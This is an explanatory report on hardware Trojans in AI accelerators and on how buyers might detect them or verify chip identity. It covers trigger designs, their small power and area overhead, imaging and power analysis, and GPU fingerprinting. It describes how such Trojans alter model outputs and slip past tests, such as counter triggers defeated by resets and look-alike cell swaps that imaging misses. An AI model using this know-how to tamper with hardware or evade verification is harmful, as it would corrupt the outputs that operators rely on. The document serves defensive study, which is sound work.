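The Trojan slowed the accelerators only a little. The largest drop was on MNIST, where the accelerator processed about 3.5% fewer pictures per second. FPGA designers measure the size of a circuit partly in lookup tables (LUTs), which carry out small logic operations, and flip-flops, which store single bits. The Trojan increased the number of LUTs by 6.71% and the number of flip-flops by 7.49% in the small MNIST design, the largest increases measured. On CIFAR-10, the increases were 2.50% and 3.98%.

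These increases are much larger than the 0.24% that Warnecke and colleagues reported. An engineer with a clean build of the same design to compare against would notice several hundred extra LUTs, but without one would have no obvious reason to think the total was too high.

Power use would be a poor clue to tampering. Ahmed and colleagues say that their altered designs stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean design, which used 1.642 watts for MNIST and 2.085 for CIFAR-10. Their detailed results include one design that differed by 11 milliwatts, which is still only about half a percent. Ten of the twelve altered designs used slightly less power than the clean one. Extra logic wouldn't normally save power, so the difference probably comes from how the tools arranged the rest of the circuit.

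### From small classifiers to language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the only measurements on real boards are for classifiers of traffic signs, digits and small photographs. The boards contained FPGAs, which researchers can reprogram in their own laboratory. Testing a Trojan in a custom chip would mean paying a foundry to make the chip.

Adapting such a Trojan from an FPGA classifier to a large GPU is also technically difficult. In a FINN accelerator, the designer knows which part of the circuit produces the logit for class 3. A GPU uses the same multipliers for every layer, and software assigns calculations to them, so a Trojan would need some way to identify which of the numbers passing through were important.

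Warnecke and colleagues partly solve this by recognising the weights' addresses in memory. Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs from their study. For other accelerators that run several models, they assume the attacker also controls the software that assigns work to the chip and can send the chosen neurons to the altered circuits. Heidary and Joardar's rewired adders don't need to identify anything, so their claim that the attack would also work on GPUs is plausible, but they tested only multipliers of the kind used in AI accelerators.

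There is less evidence on language models. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *IEEE Micro* by Dharavath and colleagues on Trojans in accelerators for Transformers, the type of model behind most current language models. They list this attack among those that severely reduced accuracy with very little extra hardware. Swarup Bhunia, a HAMLOCK co-author, told Help Net Security that he expects its trigger to work with large language models too, and that his team is still working on this.

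A classifier chooses a single label, but a language model normally writes an answer one token at a time, so changing one logit once might replace a word without changing the meaning, and later words might correct it. The risk is greater when one token decides the outcome, as with "yes" or "no", or "approve" or "reject". *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that steers a language model's choice among four answers on an Nvidia A6000, but the attack works by causing memory errors in an unaltered GPU, not through a hidden circuit.

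All these attacks also require a powerful insider, so a hospital has less reason to worry about them than a military buyer with a hostile state in its supply chain.

Researchers built or simulated all the Trojans described here, and their papers don't present a confirmed case in a commercial AI chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators, but argue that the threat is practical, citing documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules. Those backdoors make it more believable that someone could hide a malicious function in a chip, but they don't show that anyone has used one to change a model's answers. The lack of known incidents is only modestly reassuring, because an owner who saw an occasional false label would probably blame the model and might never examine the chip.

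## Testing and imaging chips for hidden circuits

An owner who suspects a hidden circuit can test the chip's outputs, compare its circuits with the design, or measure the power it draws and the radiation it emits while running. Testing the outputs is the cheapest option and needs no special equipment.

### How long a test takes to set off a trigger

A functional test feeds inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. It can find a Trojan only if the trigger fires during the test. If each random input fires the trigger with probability q, then n independent inputs fire it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

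Suppose the trigger waits for one particular 32-bit value, so each random test has a chance q = 2^-32, or about one in 4.3 billion, of firing it. A million random tests then have a 0.023% chance of firing it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 12.9 billion tests. The clean CIFAR-10 accelerator that Ahmed and colleagues built handles 1,995 images a second, so running that many tests on it would take about 75 days.

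Some triggers are far rarer than this. If a trigger needs exact values in nine pixels, each with 256 shades of grey, q is 2^-72. A real trigger would probably tolerate small differences, but testing with random pictures still wouldn't find it. The attacker knows the pattern and can present it at any time. A million tests without a wrong answer therefore show only, with 95% confidence, that q is below about three in a million for inputs like the ones tested.

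A trigger that counts answers fires on any input if the tester keeps the chip running long enough. At 1,995 pictures a second, a counter reaches one million in about 8.4 minutes and one billion in about 5.8 days. The researchers' much smaller MNIST accelerator handles 737,655 pictures a second and reaches one billion in 23 minutes.

Resetting the chip sets such a counter back to zero. FINN's own check never set off the Trojan because it reset the chip before every input. In that case q in the formula is zero, so a larger n doesn't help. The tester should therefore let the chip run without a reset for at least as long as it will run between restarts in normal use. At this speed, a machine that restarts every night processes at most about 172 million pictures between restarts, so an ordinary counter set to one billion would never fire, in the test or in service.

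The tester also has to notice the wrong answer. The clean CIFAR-10 model already mislabels about 16% of pictures, so one more error is not evidence of tampering. The tester can do better by running the same model in trusted software and comparing the logits for each picture. On an accelerator that calculates with whole numbers, the two sets of logits should match exactly. GPUs round their results, so the tester has to allow small differences.

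A single test on delivery isn't enough, because an early test could miss a Trojan that acts gradually. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six Trojans that slowly alter a model's weights. On an FPGA running a small image model, they eventually reduced accuracy to as little as 15.2%, a loss of up to 83.6 percentage points.

Many chips also contain a self-test circuit, which the factory uses to find defects. It is a poor defence against a dishonest factory. As *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out, whoever alters the chip can also alter any detection circuit inside it.

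### Checking the design before manufacture

Formal equivalence checking covers every possible input without testing each one. Engineers give a program two descriptions of the same circuit, such as the source design and the list of logic gates that the design tools produced from it. The program treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for a combination that would make the two outputs differ. If it finishes, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

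A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but a checking program can normally prove within seconds that two such circuits are equivalent. If the circuits have memory, the program usually also matches the registers, which hold values between steps, in one design with those in the other. The registers in a Trojan's counter would have no match in the clean design, so they should attract attention.

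The comparison only works if one of the two descriptions is clean, so it can't find a Trojan that the designer put in the original source. In the attack on FINN, comparing the finished gates with the generated C++ code would show no difference, because both contain the Trojan. Engineers would have to compare the hardware with the trained model itself, and Ahmed and colleagues say that tool chains like FINN typically lack a robust way to do this.

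The other difficulty is the size of the design. Islam and colleagues write that verification before manufacture scales poorly and generally can't cover several attacks in combination. Large multipliers are especially hard for equivalence checkers, and an AI accelerator consists largely of multipliers. Engineers can divide the design into blocks and check each one, but they must also check the connections between them.

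Equivalence checking would also pass the adders that Heidary and Joardar rewired to wear out early, because the adders still give the same sums. Their wiring differs in the layout, though, so comparing layouts could reveal the change.

Once the design has passed, the files go to the foundry, where someone can still change them. Designers can make this harder, for example by leaving little free space for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit, so the finished chip still needs to be examined.

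### Imaging the finished chip

A laboratory normally has to destroy a chip to see its individual logic gates. It grinds or etches the silicon away from the back until the lowest layer of circuitry is visible, then photographs this layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software compares the photographs with the layout file the designer sent to the foundry.

Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do something simple, such as inverting a bit. The comparison therefore goes cell by cell. Where the layout has an inverter, the photograph should show one.

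*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres, with smaller numbers for smaller features. The red team altered the layout files because having altered chips made would have cost much more. This didn't change the blue team's task, which was to find the places where photograph and layout disagreed.

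*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reports the results for the cells that the red team replaced and compares those results with a new analysis of the same photographs.

| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
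| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The blue team found 21 of the 24 replaced cells, and all three misses were on the newest chip. It also raised 496 false alarms, which is tolerable because an analyst can check that many small images by eye. The misses matter more, and their rate is uncertain because only six cells were replaced on each chip. Even for the 90-nanometre chip, where the team missed nothing, the true miss rate for such replacements could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

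The 2026 analysis looks at vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. It uses 50 photographs of each type of cell to work out where the vias should be, then checks whether each cell on the chip fits another type better than the one in the layout. This method found every replaced cell, but on the 65-nanometre chip the software misidentified bright specks as vias and raised thousands of false alarms. The researchers also tested the method on the same photographs they used to develop it, so it might do worse on a new chip.

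The red team had chosen its replacements more or less at random, but a knowledgeable attacker could choose cells that look alike. The 2026 study compared pairs of cells that have the same width but do different things, and scored each pair by the share of vias that line up. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.50 in the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored a perfect 1, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. This method can't detect a cell being replaced with its perfect match, even with a sharper photograph of the vias.

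Just a few such replacements can do serious harm. The researchers replaced two cells in a layout for a small 28-nanometre processor, which disabled the check on which programs may use protected functions. They didn't have the chip made.

The designer has to fix this problem before the chip is made. Leaving nine types of cell out of the 28-nanometre design removed all five perfect pairs and made the circuit only 0.013% larger. Someone who already owns an accelerator can only ask whether its designer did this. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and an H100 has much smaller features than any of these four chips.

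An attacker can also change a transistor's doping, the chemical treatment that determines how it conducts. This may leave the visible shapes intact. Special microscope techniques can show doping, but using them evenly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Even with ordinary photographs, a good image of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, costs 16 times as much as an image of a metal layer, according to the 2015 paper on self-tests.

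Most of the expense comes from preparing the chip and operating the microscope. The software is a minor part of the effort. For the 28-nanometre chip, a laptop took 20 hours to find the vias, and a person took two to four hours to review the results.

### Infrared and X-ray images

Once an inspector has removed the cooler and any lid, infrared photography can show a die's circuits as well as its markings without destroying the chip.

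The drawback is low resolution. A microscope can separate details that are about λ/(2 × NA) apart, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide an angle of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1.05 micrometres and an NA of 0.5, that is about one micrometre. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or roughly 100 per square micrometre, so the smallest visible detail would cover about 100 transistors.

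Infrared imaging can show whether a large block is missing or in the wrong place. An added circuit of 10,000 transistors would fill an area about ten micrometres square and might just be noticeable if it was all in one spot, but a replaced cell would be invisible. A motorised microscope should be able to image a whole H100 in a day, since a 12-megapixel camera at half a micrometre per pixel would need only about 270 pictures, plus some for overlap.

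X-rays have much shorter wavelengths and can show far smaller details in three dimensions. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, X-ray methods that could verify a chip without destroying it have so far needed a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped machine that produces very intense X-rays. Few synchrotrons exist, and many research groups compete for time on them.

Scanning a whole chip could also take years. If a synchrotron could scan a square 100 micrometres wide in one hour at the necessary resolution, an H100, which contains about 81,400 such squares, would take more than nine years. An inspector could scan only a few important places, such as the circuits that fetch weights, but would have to know where they are. The chip may still work after the X-rays, but removing it from its package and thinning the silicon might break it.

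### Power use and radiation

A Trojan's circuits use some power and emit some electromagnetic radiation even before it is triggered. A laboratory can look for these signals by running the same inputs on a suspect chip and a golden reference, recording the signals from each many times to average out the noise, and comparing the recordings. The test doesn't destroy the chip, and the laboratory doesn't need to know where a Trojan might be.

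This method needs a trusted chip for comparison. Testers can record several chips and then destroy them for imaging. If the images show no differences from the layout file, the recordings can serve as the golden reference for the remaining chips. The recordings are only as trustworthy as the images, and if the layout file already contained the Trojan, the reference would contain it too.

The Trojan must also be large enough to detect. According to the 2015 paper on self-tests, it must be at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that is 8 to 80 million transistors, so a Trojan could contain millions of transistors and still go undetected. A laboratory can improve its chances of finding a small Trojan by measuring radiation close to one part of the chip, or by running work that keeps the rest of the chip idle.

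Ahmed and colleagues' Trojan was much larger than this limit, yet it changed the reported power use of the MNIST design by at most 9 milliwatts, or about half a percent. Manufacturing variation can easily make two genuine chips differ by more than that.

Suppose genuine chips have a standard deviation of 2% in their power use, or about 33 milliwatts, and the laboratory rejects the 5% furthest from the average. A shift of 9 milliwatts is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The test would reject about 6% of the altered chips, compared with 5% of the genuine ones, so it would be almost useless. Measuring each chip more often wouldn't help, because the variation comes from real differences between chips.

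The researchers' power figures look like estimates from design software, so the difference on a real board might be larger or smaller. The Trojans in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* also used little power, less than 25 milliwatts, and added at most 136 lookup tables, or about 0.30%.

Average power is a crude measure, though. A detailed recording shows how power use changes over time, and an analyst could focus on when the last layer outputs its logits, which is when the Trojan in the FINN design is active. Even a small extra step might be visible there. Ahmed and colleagues compared only total power, so their results don't rule out detecting the Trojan this way.

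Researchers now often use machine learning for the comparison. Ahmed and colleagues cite a detector by Baltagi and colleagues (2026) that applies it to the power use of AI accelerators. Much of the other work on Trojan detection uses small encryption circuits, which are a poor guide to a GPU. Anyone relying on such a detector needs to know its detection rate and false-alarm rate, measured on boards and Trojans that weren't in the training data. A detector trained on only one clean board and one altered board may have learned only to tell those two boards apart.

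Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter because altered chips are presumably rare. If a detector catches 95% of altered chips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, then in a delivery of 1,000 accelerators with one altered chip, it would flag about 50 genuine chips and probably the altered one. The buyer would then need a slower test to sort the roughly 51 flagged chips.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method meant to work without a golden reference. The method turns each recording of a chip's radiation into a picture of how its frequencies change over time. A neural network extracts the main features of these pictures, and a statistical program sorts them into groups without labels showing which recordings are clean. If a Trojan switches on during some of the recordings, those recordings should form a separate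 group. The program also calculates a confidence level for the presence of two groups.

This removes the need for a trusted chip but brings back the problem of the trigger. If the Trojan never acts during the recordings, or acts in all of them, the recordings may form only one group. Different inputs can also change an accelerator's radiation when there is no Trojan, so the tester should repeat the same input many times. Repetition works well for a trigger that counts answers, but not for one that responds only to an input the tester hasn't thought of.

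### Destroying a few chips or checking all of them

Imaging gives the most detailed results, but it destroys the chips it examines. Whether those results apply to other chips depends on how the Trojan was inserted. A foundry prints the circuit with a set of masks, and every chip made with an altered set has the same change. Examining one of these chips is then as informative as examining a hundred, provided the method can detect the change. If someone altered only some of the chips, for example by having a few wafers made with a second set of masks, a small sample will probably miss them, as it would in a product certification.

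Electrical tests can cover every chip, and they are best at finding chips that differ from the rest. If 990 chips in a delivery behave alike and ten use slightly more power at the same moment, the ten deserve a closer look even without a golden reference. But if all 1,000 contain the same Trojan, comparing them with one another will not reveal it.

The two approaches therefore work better together. The buyer can record every chip, then send the most unusual ones for imaging, plus a few picked at random in case a change affects the whole delivery. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* recommends a similar order of priority, with strict control of the design files first, routine functional and power tests as a supplement, and electron microscopy where the stakes justify the cost.

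A small Trojan in only a few chips can escape both power measurements and imaging. Its effect on power may be too weak to make those chips look unusual, and a random sample of three or four will rarely include one of them. Imaging more chips improves the odds but destroys each chip imaged. If the buyer can't afford to lose more accelerators, the remaining protection is to control who has access to the masks, wafers and chips during manufacture, which an ordinary customer of a large chip company has little power to do.

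## Recognising an individual chip by its manufacturing variation

An owner with a good laboratory might extract a chip's private key, so a verifier may want a second way to identify the chip. Manufacturing variation would be much harder to transfer to another chip, and an ordinary program can measure some of it.

### Why two chips of one model differ

A foundry prints every chip of a model with the same masks, but the chips are never quite identical. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), which summarises a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, attributes the differences to materials, lithography (the printing of circuits with light), doping and other process steps. A transistor may come out slightly narrower than its counterpart on the next chip and switch a little later.

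Users don't normally notice the variation between two chips of the same design, because designers allow enough time for the slowest acceptable transistor, so both chips calculate 3 × 2 as 6. The variation appears only in things the design doesn't determine, such as which of two circuits finishes first or what value a memory cell has when the power comes on.

Faulty parts cause a coarser difference between chips. Nvidia's full design for the H200's generation has 144 streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of arithmetic units, but an H200 has only 132 of them switched on. The factory can disable different multiprocessors on different chips to avoid faulty ones, so the working multiprocessors may be in different places on two H200s.

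*SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, points out that software updates can't remove manufacturing variation. Much of the research on GPU fingerprints comes from that field, where this permanence is bad for people who don't want websites to recognise their computers. An inspector can use it to recognise a chip years after it left the factory, provided the measurement is as stable as the variation itself.

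### From enrolment to a decision

The procedure is similar for every kind of individual fingerprint:

1. Before the chip goes on sale, the manufacturer or another trusted party enrols it by measuring it several times and storing the readings in a register.
2. Later, the verifier sends a challenge, an input that determines exactly what to measure.
3. The chip runs the measurement and returns a reading, which is a list of numbers.
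4. The verifier calculates the distance between this reading and the enrolled one.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, the verifier accepts the chip.

One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences, D(x, y) = Σ |x_i − y_i|. Suppose the enrolled reading is (12, 7, 9, 4) and the same chip now returns (11, 7, 10, 4). The distance is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A different chip returns (8, 11, 6, 7), at a distance of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A threshold of 5 would accept the enrolled chip and reject the other.

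Real readings are longer and noisier, so the verifier has to measure many chips, under many conditions, before choosing a threshold.

### Physically unclonable functions

A circuit or behaviour that identifies a chip in this way is a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It is a function because each challenge produces a response. "Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, should be able to make a second chip with the same responses. This is a design goal, and each PUF needs testing to show how well it has been met.

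One well-known method uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, explain that each memory cell starts up as 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on minor manufacturing differences. Some cells give the same value nearly every time, and the pattern of these stable cells identifies the chip. Other cells give 0 about half the time and are useful only for generating random numbers. Enrolling a chip means switching its memory on several times to find out which cells are stable. An error-correcting code then repairs the occasional wrong bit.

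This kind of fingerprint can tell chips apart very well. Suppose a verifier records the values of 1,000 stable cells on a chip, and 50 of them differ when the same chip is read again. A different chip would differ in about 500, because each of its cells has an even chance of matching. If the cells are independent, the standard deviation of that number is about 16, so a verifier who rejects any chip with more than 250 mismatches would practically never accept a wrong chip by accident.

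Reading the memory before anything else writes to it is difficult. Van Aubel and colleagues couldn't use the registers or cache of an AMD E-350 processor as a fingerprint, even at the earliest stages of start-up. Some registers already contained pieces of text such as "GNU core", evidently left by the program that starts the operating system. They had more success with an Nvidia GTX 295, an old graphics card, because they could read enough untouched memory, but they found no usable pattern on a newer generation of GPU. A verifier therefore shouldn't expect to read start-up patterns from a current accelerator unless its manufacturer provides a way.

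Cambou also warned that someone who studies a memory-based PUF closely can sometimes copy or approximate it. He proposed a "liveness test", in which software measures the chip repeatedly and checks for the natural noise and drift of real silicon. The idea is reasonable, but SEMI's account gives no error rates for it.

Timing is the other main source of fingerprints. It is easier to use on a finished GPU because any program can start many calculations at once and record how long they take or the order in which they finish.

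### DrawnApart, a GPU fingerprint from a web page

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a web page could tell apart GPUs of the same model. The page asks the GPU to draw several points in parallel. One point requires a long calculation and the others need almost none, so the total drawing time depends mainly on the unit that handles that point. The page repeats the test with the long calculation assigned to different points or combinations of points, and the list of times is the fingerprint. Machine-learning software then matches the list to the most similar known device.

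The researchers tested 88 devices of nine types in the laboratory. These are some of their best results:

| GPU | Devices | Accuracy by guessing | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| Intel UHD Graphics 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 55.5% |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% |

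To test whether the software was recognising the chip or something else about the computer, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two computers. The software still identified each machine by its processor. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, and the identifications moved with the processors. This is convincing evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the chip, although the test covered only two computers.

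The method did much worse outside the laboratory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices over seven months. The software identified the right device 5.44% of the time when each device was enrolled with one set of seven measurements, and 9.22% of the time with ten sets. Both used far fewer measurements than the 500 or so per device at which accuracy had peaked in the laboratory. Guessing would have been right about once in 2,000 tries, so the method could distinguish devices better than chance, but it was far too inaccurate for an inspector to use.

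In *DrawnApart*, a longer 2026 version of the paper, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues also tested whether a website could use fingerprints to accept or reject visitors. They compared each fingerprint with the typical one for the GPU description sent by the visitor's browser. A threshold that accepted 1% of false descriptions (the false-match rate) rejected 80.6% of true ones (the false-rejection rate). At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the false-rejection rate was 91.0%. A website could ask rejected visitors for a second proof of identity, but an inspector who rejected four out of five genuine accelerators would learn very little. The test also checked only GPU descriptions, and telling apart two units with the same description is normally harder.

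Later methods avoid drawing and timing by having the GPU's own units compete directly. In a prototype that Laor and colleagues described in 2022, parallel workers raced for a lock that only one could hold at a time, and the order in which they got it was the fingerprint. The prototype was 98% accurate on the Intel HD 2500 computers and took 150 milliseconds, compared with 8 seconds for the drawing method. In *Poster*, a short 2025 paper, Laor and Oren found that a similar method called LockedApart was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in the Chrome browser, but they had only six identical Nvidia machines.

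Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, tested a method called AtomicIncrement on a larger group, and it identified the right device out of 500 with 70% accuracy. They also analysed over 2 million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various conditions.

### A race between processor groups on the H200

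Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel adapted AtomicIncrement to data-centre chips in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program runs directly on the GPU, without a browser. A GPU runs many copies of a program, called threads, at once. After a warm-up, one thread in each streaming multiprocessor (the processor groups described above) waits briefly and then adds 1 to a counter shared by the whole chip.

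The counter can handle only one addition at a time. Each thread records the value it finds, which shows when its turn came. If three groups take part and the counter starts at 0, one chip might produce (0, 2, 1) and another (1, 2, 0). The distance between these lists is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The program repeats the race over many rounds, periodically resynchronises the groups, and joins all the recorded values into one long fingerprint.

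The challenge is a number called a seed. It determines which thread in each group takes part and how long that thread waits, both of which change from round to round, so a different seed produces a different race. Like the nonce in attestation, a fresh seed stops someone from reusing a saved answer. Tee and Happel compared fingerprints from eight GPUs with 16 seeds each and found that different seeds gave clearly different results.

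The main test used 24 Nvidia H200s rented through the cloud service vast.ai. The program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, eight runs served for enrolment and two for verification, and the results are averages over the possible ways of dividing the runs. Each verification run was matched to the enrolled fingerprint with the smallest summed absolute difference from it.

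| Verification | Correct chip | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right 4.2% of the time. The result is also easier to interpret than DrawnApart's, because a plain sum of differences was enough to find the match without machine learning.

A single run failed about once in 80 tries, probably because fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot. If failures were independent, two runs would both fail about once in 6,400 tries. But a second run also gives a wrong chip another chance to match, which nearly doubles a small false-match rate. The same disturbance may affect two runs in quick succession, so it would be safer to leave some time between them.

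The intervals overstate how certain the result is. The lower limit of 98.5% is roughly what one would calculate from 240 independent successes (24 chips times two seeds times five pairs of runs). Repeated runs on the same chip are not independent evidence about H200s in general, so this result is much weaker than one from 240 different chips would be.

Tee and Happel also don't report moving a chip from one server to another. The order of the race might partly depend on the server's cooling or power supply, in which case the fingerprint would identify the combination of chip and server. The processor swap in the DrawnApart study makes this less likely, but someone should repeat that experiment with H200s.

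### Rejecting a chip that nobody enrolled

In the test with 24 H200s, every chip examined was already enrolled, so the software only had to pick the nearest match among the 24. An inspector looking for substitutes has a harder task, because a substitute may never have been enrolled. The nearest-match method would always wrongly identify an unenrolled chip as one of the 24.

To reject a chip it has no record of, the verifier needs a distance threshold, and accurate nearest-match identification doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. Suppose a noisy reading is at distance 40 from the chip's own record and 45 from the nearest other record. The nearest-match method identifies the chip correctly, but a threshold of 50 would accept both records as matches, and a threshold of 30 would reject both.

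Tee and Happel published their code and data, so someone could already run a first version of the missing test. They would remove one chip's record from the register, measure how close that chip's readings come to the other 23 records, and repeat this for every chip. This would give a rough false-match rate for each threshold, alongside the false-rejection rate.

A false-match rate estimated from 24 chips would be very rough, because they form only 276 different pairs (24 × 23 / 2). Even if a threshold produced no false matches among those pairs, the true rate could be as high as 1.1% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/276)). This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the pairs as independent, when each chip belongs to 23 of them and one unusual chip affects them all.

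### Confirming one chip or searching a register

A false-match rate of 1% may be tolerable when the verifier already knows which chip it is supposed to be checking. The operator declares a serial number, or the chip supplies a device certificate, and the verifier compares the reading with that one record, so a wrong chip has a 1% chance of passing.

Searching the whole register means comparing a chip with every record, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of records. If one in 10,000 comparisons between different chips produces a match, a search among 100,000 enrolled chips returns about 10 false matches. An unenrolled chip would almost certainly match something, and an enrolled chip's own record would be mixed in with about 10 others.

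The last column of the next table gives the number of chips a laboratory would have to compare with one another, with no false matches, to show at 95% confidence that the false-match rate is no higher than the rate in that row. This again assumes that the pairs are independent.

| False-match rate | False matches in a search of 100,000 records | Chips needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1,000 | 25 |
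| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 246 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.1 | 2,449 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chips, so a hundredfold better guarantee needs only about ten times as many chips. A large cloud company could afford a test on 246 H200s. At 2.9 seconds a run, ten runs with one seed take about 29 seconds per chip, and the chips can run in parallel.

Testing with several seeds could also reduce the rate at which wrong chips pass. If a wrong chip has a 1% chance of passing with one seed and the results are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing with two and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance with three. But two chips with the same groups disabled might resemble each other whatever the seed, so the laboratory has to measure the combined rate. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of GPUs to require more fingerprints at both enrolment and verification.

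A verifier should therefore use the fingerprint to confirm a declared identity wherever possible. A search still helps narrow down where an unmarked chip came from, as long as the verifier treats the results as candidates and examines them by other means.

### Ageing, temperature and transport

Tee and Happel don't yet know whether an H200's fingerprint stays stable through years of use, transport, loss of power and changes in temperature. If it doesn't, they suggest modelling how the fingerprint changes or enrolling each chip under several conditions.

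DrawnApart identified the ten Intel HD 2500 computers with 93.0% accuracy in its main test, but with only 50.3% accuracy when they were restarted. Some devices kept a stable fingerprint, but others changed significantly with each restart. Temperature had no effect between 26.4 and 37 °C, but a busy accelerator warms up by much more than that. The laboratory tests didn't control the GPU's voltage.

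The results over time were more encouraging. In the volunteers' data, fingerprints from the same device drifted slowly but stayed much more alike than those from different devices for over 130 days. That is short compared with the several years an accelerator normally spends in a data centre. The verifier could keep up with slow ageing by replacing the enrolled reading after each successful check, but if it ever accepted the wrong chip, that chip's reading would replace the genuine one.

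Nobody knows exactly what these timing methods measure. Specialists in web graphics told Laor and colleagues that the differences might come from power consumption or from how each chip responds to temperature. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret. If power or heat does affect the timings, moving a card to a server with better cooling could change its fingerprint, and a verifier would have to enrol it again after every move. Each new enrolment would need a trusted witness to confirm that it is still the same chip.

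### Simulation and the use of many functions

The other open problem is whether someone could fake a fingerprint. The method is secure only if nobody can calculate the right fingerprint in time without having the chip. Tee and Happel say that testing this would take several rounds of attempted attacks and would be much easier with inside knowledge of how the GPU works. They haven't done this testing yet, and their accuracy figures don't show how well the method resists attack, because all 24 chips ran the program as intended.

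They reply that a verifier need not rely on one function. Researchers could develop many different fingerprinting programs, and an adversary would be unlikely to defeat all of them. Even an adversary who had defeated every known program would have to worry that the next challenge might use a new one.

This argument is good but hard to put into practice. The verifier can only compare a reading with an enrolled one, so before each chip is sold, the trusted party has to run every program on it that the verifier will later use. A program written afterwards can't be used on chips already in service until someone brings them in or visits them to enrol them again. The programs also have to stay secret until they are used.

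The verifier can use only seeds that were enrolled in advance. If it checks a chip once a day for five years and never reuses a seed, enrolment has to cover about 1,826 seeds. At eight 2.9-second runs per seed, this takes nearly 12 hours per chip. That is feasible for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the manufacturer would have to agree to it. Fewer runs per seed or less frequent checks would shorten enrolment. The register also has to be kept secret, because anyone with a copy would know the expected answers.

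Laor and colleagues estimate that DrawnApart could offer 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110 challenges if each combines up to five operations from a list of ten. Recording the answers to all of them at one per second would take over 30 hours. However, the team used a single operation throughout their experiments on false descriptions, and they haven't shown that all 111,110 challenges distinguish devices equally well.

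### Hidden circuits and firmware changes

SEMI lists chips modified with Trojans among the threats that led to interest in fingerprinting. Whether a fingerprint helps depends on when the Trojan was added to the chip.

If a foundry added the Trojan before enrolment, the chip would pass every later fingerprint check. The extra circuit might have shifted the timing slightly, but nobody has a reading of the same chip without it. Comparing the chip with others doesn't help much, because every genuine chip has a different fingerprint. There is also no particular reason to expect a small circuit on the path that carries weights to affect the order in which processor groups reach a counter.

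Adding a circuit to a finished GPU is practically impossible, so an attacker who wants to insert a Trojan after enrolment would normally have to replace the whole chip with an altered one. Fingerprinting should detect the substitution because the new chip's fingerprint would not match the enrolled one, just as an honest replacement of the same model would not match.

An FPGA is different because a new bitstream can add a hidden circuit at any time. To take the fingerprint, the verifier would probably load a measuring design that temporarily replaces some or all of the operator's circuit. A match would confirm which FPGA it is, but not what the operator loads afterwards.

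The effect of a firmware change on a GPU is harder to predict. Firmware that only changes the displayed model name should not affect the race. A higher clock speed might also have little effect if it speeds up all the processor groups equally, because the fingerprint records their order. But firmware that changes the relative speed of different parts of the chip, or how the chip distributes work, could alter the fingerprint a great deal.

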